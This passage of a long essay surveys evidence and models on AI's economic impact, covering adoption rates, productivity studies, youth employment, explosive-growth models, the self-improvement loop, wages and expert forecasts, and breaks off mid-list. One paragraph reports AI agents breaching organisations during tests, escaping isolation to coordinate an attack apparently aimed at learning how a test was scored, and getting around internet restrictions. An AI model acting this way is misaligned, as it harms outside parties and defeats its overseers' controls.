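Many of the people who count as users don't use AI much. In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and it assisted with 6.3% of all working hours, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* That share of hours was up from 4.1% in late 2024, but it fell back to 5.3% in the August wave. The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are relying on AI more heavily, but Bick and colleagues find that average weekly hours among people who use it for work have stayed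 flat, so most of the increase seems to come from new users.

Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". They show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which ones they do and which ones AI regularly helps them with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI. The rate is 87% among computer and information research scientists and 5% among animal caretakers. But even for the task with the highest rate of AI use, reading documents to gather technical information, only 61% of the workers who do it use AI for it.

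Few people pay for AI themselves. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites card data from PNC Bank suggesting that about 2% of US households pay for a generative AI subscription, compared with roughly 25% for streaming. The AI share had grown by about 155% in a year. It excludes subscriptions that employers buy.

Consumers have shown even less interest in AI agents, which carry out tasks for users instead of only answering questions. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that people booked 320 million Uber rides in the week of Halloween 2026, while agents booked four rides. Booking a ride takes less than a minute, so an agent saves little time. The figure is a poor guide to demand for agents that write software, because those tasks can take hours.

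### Why the figures for firms differ

Official figures for firms are lower than those for workers. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7% of firms with employees used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% did in October 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) explains that the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function. Under the new question, the share was 17% at the start and 24% by October 2026. If the two series are joined, the sudden jump in late 2025 comes from the change in wording.

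Large firms are more likely to use AI. In the October figures, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

This helps to explain why some published estimates are much higher. TechInformed contrasts the Census figure of about 18% of firms at the end of 2025 with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimate that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. Both could be right. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten workers each and one firm with a thousand. If only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms have adopted it, but that firm employs about half of all workers. The two surveys also have different respondents, and a firm may count as an adopter because one department uses a chatbot.

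Trying AI is also much easier than building a business around it. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses that had taken part in the bank's training programme, 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These firms are not typical of small businesses, but the gap is probably at least as wide elsewhere.

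### From faster tasks to national output

In controlled studies, AI often makes people much faster at particular tasks. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks and offered half of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed more than 5,000 customer support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. It helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average, with larger gains for beginners.

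The gains are not universal, and people can misjudge them. In 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced software developers, allowing AI on a random half of their tasks. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. The developers' mistake is still a reason to be careful with self-reported time savings.

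Finishing a task faster also doesn't guarantee more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). People still have to decide what to build, test it and find customers, and these slower steps limit how much of the extra code gets released. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, since a program that a company writes for its own use may never be downloaded.

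Companies report a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Smaller firms are somewhat more positive. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 44% reported a positive financial effect and 27% reported no effect so far.

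Bick and colleagues set out a simple way to estimate how much AI raises productivity across the whole economy. Their method multiplies each task's share of all work by the share of workers who use AI for it and by the productivity gain AI gives those workers, then adds up the results for all tasks. Their published distribution of use implies that workers use AI for roughly 20% of the tasks they perform. If AI raised productivity on those tasks by 15%, as in the customer support study, output per hour would rise by about 3%. This estimate is probably too high, because someone who regularly uses AI for a task may not use it every time.

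Workers' own estimates are a little lower. The FRED Blog puts the time saved by AI at 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026. For the 45% of workers who use AI, this is about 5% of their working time, which matches the productivity gain reported in The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*.

If workers spent all the time they saved producing more, AI would have added about 0.6 percentage points a year to US productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. That is close to the 0.7 points that Oliner and Sichel attributed to information technology in the late 1990s. The estimated gain has been smaller since late 2024, at 0.3 to 0.4 points a year, and workers presumably spend some of the saved time on longer breaks. But these estimates leave out any work that AI does without an employee's involvement.

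National statistics cannot confirm effects of this size, because productivity growth often changes by more than half a point from year to year for other reasons, such as recessions or shifts between industries. Total factor productivity has also grown more slowly than output per hour recently, which suggests that some of the growth in output per hour comes from extra capital, including the equipment AI companies are buying, rather than from more efficient work. Executives would also find it hard to notice a 2% gain spread over several years, so the nine in ten who report no effect don't contradict the workers who report saving time.

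### What has happened to jobs

The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to track employment by age in jobs more exposed to AI, such as software development, and less exposed, such as nursing. It compared workers within the same firm to allow for firms that were shrinking for unrelated reasons. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. The fall was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it.

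In their August 2026 update, the gap had widened to 19%. The title still begins *No Widespread Displacement* because older workers have not seen a similar fall. Esposito and Zhang cite a separate tracker from Revelio Labs, which analyses online career profiles. In that tracker, the gap in August was 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages.

The relative fall of 19% may reflect employers hiring fewer of these young people while hiring more people elsewhere. It doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. In the PYMNTS survey, small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off because of it.

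In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared workers who had started using chatbots with those who had not. Two years after adoption, they ruled out an average effect larger than 2% on either earnings or hours.

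Esposito and Zhang instead compared whole industries, using official figures for jobs gained and lost at US workplaces in 72 industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Workplaces that existed before ChatGPT lost more jobs in industries more exposed to language models, but the difference was only 1.1 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 2.5. More exposed industries did not gain more jobs at new workplaces.

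These studies conflict less than they appear to because they measure different things. Suppose 5% of an industry's workers are young people in exposed occupations. If their employment falls by 16%, the industry loses 0.8% of its jobs, which is well within the margin of error in Esposito and Zhang's comparison. The Danish study follows people who have jobs, so it would miss graduates who were never hired. It would also miss any effect shared by users and non-users. Denmark also differs from the United States in many ways, and the Danish data end earlier.

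Timing weakens the American finding, because ChatGPT appeared as US interest rates were rising sharply and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. The comparison within firms removes shocks that affected everyone at a company equally, but a company that wanted to save money may have cut junior programmers first even without AI. The gap kept widening in 2026, long after the boom ended, which makes AI a more plausible cause but doesn't prove it.

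There are also early signs of new work. Two studies cited by Esposito and Zhang estimate that generative AI increased the formation of new firms by 10% to 20% in the industries where it helps founders most. These firms tend to be small, and some may never employ anyone but the founder. If AI creates jobs this way, job losses will appear in payroll statistics before the gains do.

### Early signs of the extremes

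Averages of this kind could miss the beginnings of a much better or much worse future. On the good side, AI systems have started to produce research. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Outside mathematics, it is harder to verify a result or decide who deserves the credit. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, but the New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents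 investigate the questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Verified proofs are an achievement, but they don't yet show that AI can take research from a question to a useful product without people.

AI agents have broken into computers they had no permission to enter. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.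 In September, the Press Trust of India reported, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused most work with its most capable models. These incidents show that agents can exceed their limits in large numbers and harm outsiders before anyone stops them. In the July cases, though, the developers had set the agents hacking tasks, so those cases are not evidence that agents attack strangers in ordinary use.

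### What four years of data can test

Contrary to some predictions, AI has not caused mass unemployment within a few years of ChatGPT's release, nor has it been a fad that people tried and dropped. US payrolls so far also show no sudden shock of the kind Esposito and Zhang model. In their model, paid working hours fall by 4.6% straight away if AI becomes 50% more efficient in its use of computing and every firm benefits at once but takes time to sell more.

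If the same improvement spreads over seven years, hours never fall more than 0.23% below their previous path. That is too small to see in payroll data, so the national totals would look the same today whether this model is right or AI has no effect on jobs. The two cases should differ within occupations, because a slow transition should first reduce the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs. The payroll records of young workers fit that prediction, which makes them more informative than the national totals.

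Even a clear effect in 2026 would not show how large AI's impact will eventually be. A technology on the scale of the internet and one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could look alike after four years, given how long steam took to affect growth. And if AI becomes able to do nearly everything people can, the small gains measured from using today's chatbots for some tasks will be a poor guide to what follows.

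The data are even weaker on whether the future divides between a golden age and hardship. If AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, spread evenly over thirty years, the chance of getting through the first four years safely is almost 99%. Someone who began with even odds between this view and no risk at all should therefore still give it a probability of 49.7% after four safe years. Incidents like the attack on Hugging Face are more informative because they are more frequent than catastrophes, but nobody knows how many to expect for each disaster, or whether they will still predict disasters if security improves.

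## What growth models predict

Estimates of AI's effect on growth from economists' models differ by a factor of several hundred. In the lowest, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. In the highest, the world economy grows by 30% a year or more, compared with about 3% today. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much work AI will be able to do.

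### Adding up savings task by task

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper treats the economy as a collection of tasks and uses Hulten's theorem to calculate the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) as the share of GDP from tasks affected by AI, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

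In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) split his calculation into four inputs and replace three of the values with their own.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, main estimate | Aghion and Bunel, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
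| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7–12.4% |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.07–1.24 |

In Acemoglu's column, AI could affect tasks that make up about 20% of GDP, but it is worth using for only 23% of them, or 4.6% of the economy. Firms that use it for these tasks save 27% of labour costs. Labour is 57% of the total cost, so the tasks become about 15% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a saving of 0.7% across the economy over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

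Aghion and Bunel's main estimate is almost ten times as high, although none of their changes looks extreme. The 23% came from a study of computer vision at current prices. If computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, the same study implies that about half of such tasks will be worth automating within ten years. The biggest change is to the exposed share of the economy, which they triple by using a study that measures exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks. That study's result is a share of tasks, so they have to assume that the exposed tasks account for a similar share of GDP.

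Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also uses Acemoglu's framework, but updates the inputs and includes a wider range of affected occupations. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* adds the links between industries that buy from one another and estimates TFP growth of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) estimates a TFP gain of 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States and up to 50% less for the other G7 countries. Haskel and Corrado cite a wider range of published estimates for labour productivity growth, from Acemoglu's 0.12 points a year to 3.5.

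Acemoglu's figure already looks too low. He expects AI to affect 4.6% of the economy within ten years, but the survey by Bick and colleagues implies that American workers already use it for roughly a fifth of their tasks. Workers report saving 2.2% of their working hours. If they turned all of that time into output, and labour accounts for 57% of costs, TFP would be about 1.3% higher, nearly double the total gain he predicts for the decade. Self-reported savings can't refute his estimate, but they make the OECD's range more plausible.

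Even on the higher estimates, AI could match or exceed the internet's economic impact but would not approach that of the Industrial Revolution. Aghion and Bunel also estimate AI's effect by analogy. If AI repeats what information technology did for American productivity from the mid-1990s, it will add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. If it repeats what electricity did for Europe in the 1920s, it will add 1.3. The top of their task-based range, 1.24, is just below the electricity figure.

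However, the calculation leaves out AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu dismisses this effect in one sentence, even though a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing could double productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that they leave it out too, although they expect it to raise growth permanently. They add that their estimate could be too high because a few large companies control the data and computing power that new AI firms need and could keep competitors out.

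### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem holds for small changes. If AI made some tasks almost free, people would spend a smaller share of their money on them, so further improvements in those tasks would matter less. For example, a hospital where AI reads scans instantly would still need nurses to look after patients.

How severe this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people use more of one thing and less of another when relative prices change. At an elasticity of one half, a task that becomes 10% cheaper than the rest attracts only about 5% more use. Suppose that tasks worth a share *s* of output become *x* times as productive and nothing else changes. At this elasticity, output is multiplied by

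1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*x*).

If the tasks are worth 20% of output, doubling their productivity raises output by 11%. A tenfold improvement raises it by 22%, and an infinite one by only 25%, because the formula reduces to 1/(1 − *s*). The tasks' share of spending falls from 20% to about 2% when they are ten times as productive. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that activities whose productivity barely rises, such as live music, take up a growing share of costs as everything else gets cheaper.

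Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built the effect into a model of growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As Erdil and Besiroglu explain in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), an economy in this model can automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary rate. The model also helps explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate without limit.

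The 25% gain assumes, however, that the people who did the automated tasks contribute nothing afterwards. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, the bottlenecks weaken. Erdil and Besiroglu show that the multiplier is then squared at this elasticity.

| Share of tasks that AI makes free | Output multiplied by, if nobody moves | Output multiplied by, if people move to the remaining tasks |
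|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The same model can therefore support either side of the debate over how disruptive AI could be, depending on the share of tasks automated. Automating a fifth of tasks raises output by about as much as a decade or two of ordinary growth, while automating nine tenths raises it a hundredfold.

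These multipliers are very sensitive to the elasticity, which nobody has measured for AI. Studies of how readily machines replace workers in the United States give values between 0.45 and 0.87. With 10% of tasks left to people, output rises about 66-fold at the low value and about 50-million-fold at the high one. The second figure is absurd as a forecast because it assumes an unlimited supply of the automated tasks, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the supply would be finite. If AI did only nine times as much work as people do, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run the equivalent of at most 100 million workers.

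The time that automation takes matters as much as the final multiplier. A hundredfold rise over 80 years means growth of about 6% a year, while the same rise over 17 years means growth above 30%. Even slow automation can eventually bring fast growth, because removing the last bottlenecks raises output the most. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks every year for a century and people move to the rest. On the numbers in the last column, output grows by 2% in the first year and by 4% in the fiftieth, so growth would look ordinary for the first half of the century. Output grows by 23% in the year when the remaining share falls from 10% to 9%, and growth passes 30% a year only when about 8% of tasks are left.

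### When growth feeds on itself

Models of explosive growth add a feedback loop. AI does the work, the work produces more output, and people invest part of that output in more AI. Whether growth then accelerates depends on how strong the loop is, which a single equation can show. Let *x* be the size of the economy relative to today, and suppose that it grows according to

d*x*/d*t* = *c* · *x*^*p*.

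The left side is the amount the economy adds each year. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the growth rate, *c* · *x*^(*p* − 1). If *p* is 1, the growth rate stays constant. If *p* is below 1, the growth rate falls as the economy gets bigger, and if *p* is above 1, it rises. Each case in the table starts with growth of 3% a year.

| *p* | Size of the economy after 50 years | Growth rate by then | What happens afterwards |
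|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 times today's | 1.7% | growth keeps fading |
| 1 | 4.5 times | 3% | growth stays the same |
| 1.5 | 16 times | 12% | growth passes 30% in year 60, and the equation reaches infinity in year 67 |

No real economy can become infinite, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy, must limit growth before that point.

AI could push the economy over the threshold by letting investment produce labour, the one major input it can't produce now. Erdil and Besiroglu start from a standard model in which output comes from physical inputs and ideas. Ideas get harder to find, and in the US figures they use, research effort that grows by 1% a year yields TFP growth of only about 0.32% a year. For growth to accelerate, that 0.32 plus the return on the inputs an economy can build must exceed 1. Today an economy can build machines but not people, and machines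 account for roughly 0.3, so the total is only about 0.6. If AI can do any job a person does, the economy can build workers as well. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines produce about twice as much, so the return rises to about 1 and the total to about 1.32.

AI may be able to cause explosive growth without improving research. In a second model, Erdil and Besiroglu hold technology fixed and let investment pay for more digital workers. They estimate that hardware able to match the computation in a human brain cost about $15,000 per worker at 2023 prices. At that cost, an economy that invested 20% of its output would grow by more than 30% a year. The estimate of the brain's computing needs is very uncertain. If the true figure is ten times as high, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, although hardware costs that halve every two and a half years would offset the difference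 in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which physical work would need.

Other economists find similar thresholds. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the field in 2020 and found models that predict anything from a modest acceleration to infinite output in finite time, depending on how fully AI replaces people. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which advances in one help research in the others. In a simple simulation, complete automation of software research and just 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or infinite growth, within six years. This result depends on recent trends in AI progress continuing far beyond anything observed so far.

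### Objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each one "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth if AI can do most or all work.

Physical limits seem to be the weakest objection to explosive growth. Sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy to the Earth as people use, and buildings cover about 1.5% of the habitable land. Such limits will end explosive growth at some point, but output could rise a hundredfold first. How fast people can build is a more serious constraint. China sustained growth of about 10% a year, with a peak of about 15%, while it was catching up with richer countries. Explosive growth would require roughly twice the fastest pace on record, across the whole world.

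Regulation could block AI from hospitals and courts, or restrict the largest training runs. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments would keep such limits for decades when the rewards from AI were so large. They point to Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got around the bans, and Parliament repealed them by the 1840s. The comparison is slightly flawed, because Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using technology that it used freely itself. Nuclear power may be a closer comparison, because many countries have restricted it at home for decades.

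Ideas could also become harder to find than past figures suggest. If the return to research fell to zero, growth would no longer accelerate by the first route, but cheap digital workers could still produce a long burst of growth. People may also insist on human teachers, therapists or athletes, and Erdil and Besiroglu treat such jobs as a bottleneck. Even if these jobs made up 25% of tasks and people were very reluctant to accept substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of one third), output would rise eightfold. This increase would count as explosive only if it took less than eight years.

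Objections that are each unlikely to be decisive can still make a strong case together. If five of them each had a one-in-five chance of being decisive, and they were independent, the chance that none applied would be only 33%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to hold or fail together, since a very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, and this raises the chance that none applies. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can replace human workers in nearly everything. Their estimate assumes such AI and covers only output, so it doesn't imply even odds of a golden age.

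### How strong the research loop is now

AI systems already write much of the code that their developers use, which creates a feedback loop within the AI industry. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the current strength of that loop. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. This happens if the loop's strength is above 1, the same kind of threshold as *p* = 1.

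They multiply three quantities:

- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. It has tripled each year, and so, roughly, has research effort, so a 1% increase in effort yields about a 1% increase in efficiency.
- The effect of efficiency on capability. Capability here means the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds 6.5 points.
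- The effect of capability on research. This is the least certain quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be.

For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 6.5 points would have to multiply research productivity by about 2.7 again, a gain of about 15% per point. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

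The best available estimate is that each point adds about 9% to productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point, compounded. On this estimate, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. A loop of that strength would still speed up progress, because each 1% of progress from other sources would lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3% including the original 1%. But progress would slow again if researchers and computing power stopped growing.

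Small changes to the inputs can determine whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably an exaggeration, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point. But one recent estimate is that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold each year, not threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the current 9%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

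The 9% is also an average over a period in which the benefit was probably rising. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain had come with the last four of the 16 points, the recent rate would be about 19% a point. In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The estimate is useful mainly for showing what AI companies would have to measure to settle the question.

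Even a loop that crosses the threshold might not stay there. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by half at most. Some improvements also have ceilings. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that fade unless AI learns to improve the remaining parts.

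*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts something similar for a different reason. Adding AI agents to a research problem produces more repetition and waste, so progress may be closer to linear than explosive. It still predicts destabilising changes within a few years.

An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might become extremely good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, while its usefulness in ordinary businesses improved slowly. Algorithms would then improve at an explosive rate without a similar rise in GDP growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It fits what has happened so far, since AI has produced hundreds of new proofs but has had hardly any visible effect on company profits.

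### What happens to wages

All these models predict output, and output can grow rapidly while wages fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task a person can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simplest first. Automation then lowers wages by pushing people into a shrinking set of tasks, while the growing supply of machines raises wages by making the remaining human tasks scarcer and more valuable.

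A small example with the bottleneck model shows both forces. Suppose there are nine machines for every person, and a machine does an automated task exactly as well as a person. The elasticity is one half, and output and wages both start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per person | Wage | Share of output paid to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
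| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% |
| 80% | 9 | 3.2 | 36% |
| 90% or more | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Wages more than quadruple while people still do tasks that machines can't, then fall steeply in the final stage of automation, although output keeps rising. Once machines can do 90% of tasks, there is enough machine labour that people are no scarcer than machines. A worker then earns only what a machine produces in the same job, and adding more machines raises output but not pay.

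In this example the wage ends where it started, but today's economy has already automated many tasks. If the economy is now at the 50% row, full automation would cut wages by more than two thirds. More machines would postpone the fall. With 99 machines per person, wages would keep rising until machines could do about 90% of tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, in which wages can fall before AGI arrives if automation outpaces the supply of machines.

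Whether wages ever collapse depends on whether human abilities have a limit. If there are always more complex tasks that only people can do, and automation advances through them slowly enough, wages can rise forever. If machines can eventually do every human task, wages collapse at that point. They fall further if people and machines compete for a resource in fixed supply, such as land, but may recover if automated research keeps making everything more productive, including human work.

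This is a more precise version of the claim that AI leads to either prosperity or hardship, except that both occur in the same economy. At the bottom of the table, the economy is ten times as rich as it was at the start, but someone who lives on wages is no better off.

### Whether thresholds create two peaks

Growth models seem to support a two-peaked future because they contain thresholds. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) plots five published paths for GDP per person to 2050, including an intelligence explosion, modest growth and human extinction. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the wide spread between the paths largely to a disagreement about inputs. AI researchers expect AGI, most economists do not, and the low estimates consider only the abilities of recent models. A gap between the paths is therefore not evidence that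 outcomes in between are improbable. Assuming that AI would automate half of all tasks, for example, would produce a path in the middle.

Crossing the threshold also makes less difference than it seems to. In the equation above, an economy with *p* = 1.1 takes 333 years to reach infinity, and after 50 years its growth rate has risen only from 3% to 3.5%. Suppose every value of *p* from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally likely, so that the chance of being over the threshold is one half. After 50 years, there is a 77% chance that growth is below 5% and a 23% chance that it is between 5% and 12%. The probability falls steadily as the growth rate rises, so there is no second peak.

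Wider uncertainty about *p* can produce a two-peaked forecast of growth. If every value from 0.5 to 2.5 is equally likely, then after 50 years there is a 38% chance that growth is below 5%, a 17% chance that it is between 5% and 30%, and a 45% chance that it has passed 30% or that the equation has already reached infinity. In reality, the runaway cases would cluster near whatever limit stopped them. A two-peaked forecast is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks the loop could be very strong, but a threshold alone doesn't justify it.

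Uncertainty about timing also fills the gap between outcomes. Suppose that growth will certainly jump from 3% to 30% at some date between 2030 and 2100, with every year equally likely. The growth rate in 2060 then has two peaks, with a 57% chance of 3% and a 43% chance of 30%. The size of the economy in 2060, however, will be 2.7 times today's if the jump has not happened, about 9 times if it happened in 2055, 28 times if in 2050 and nearly 290 times if in 2040. On a logarithmic scale, the outcomes after a jump are spread evenly, with no second peak. Whether the future has two peaks therefore depends on whether it is measured by the growth rate or the size of the economy, and people who live through the transition will care about both.

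How well people live depends on who owns the machines, so none of these distributions measures it. In the last row of the wage table, output per person is 10, of which 1 comes from work and 9 from machines. Everyone would have 10 if they owned equal shares of the machines, but if a few people owned them all, everyone else would live on 1. Many arrangements fall between these extremes. For example, a one-third tax on the machines' income, divided equally, would give a person who owned no machines an income of 4, close to the highest wage in the table, if it did not discourage people from building machines.

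## How large an impact experts forecast

Growth models give different results mostly because their builders choose different inputs, such as how much work AI will take over and how soon. In forecasting surveys, people consider all these inputs together and estimate how likely each outcome is. Their answers are only opinions, but because they are numerical, they show how many informed people expect AI to have a larger impact than any earlier invention.

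### AI's level on the Technological Richter Scale

The most direct evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute asks panellists how likely AI is to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. Experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public answered in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026.

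| Group | Level 7 or lower | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 30% | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34.5% | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | – | – | – | – | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The percentages are from the 2026 survey, and the averages cover only people who answered both times. The public's percentages are missing here, but the institute describes them as meaningfully more conservative.

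Experts give AI a 70% chance of reaching at least level 8, which includes electricity and the internet. They must give it a 35% to 70% chance of outdoing the internet, depending on how much of their level 8 probability is for impacts larger than the internet's. The chance that it will outdo every earlier invention is between 11% and 35%, and probably near the low end, since AI would have to pass everything at level 9. On these figures, the weaker version of the first claim is about as likely as not, while the stronger version is a minority view.

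The experts' distribution has a single peak at level 8, the level of electricity. If none of their probability lies below level 6, their average of 8.06 implies about 20% at level 7 and 10% at level 6, so the probabilities fall on both sides of level 8. Among experts who answered twice, the share who thought level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026.

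Although the averages rose, about three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. Another 15% went up by more than a level, and 11% went down by more than a level.

The 2040 deadline also matters, because most experts were rating a world without artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute asked about AGI too, defined here as a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Someone who expects AI to outrank fire by 2070 could still place it at level 8 in 2040.

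### Forecasts for growth, work and wealth

Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts that official statistics can eventually check. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average. They considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

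- In the slow scenario, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
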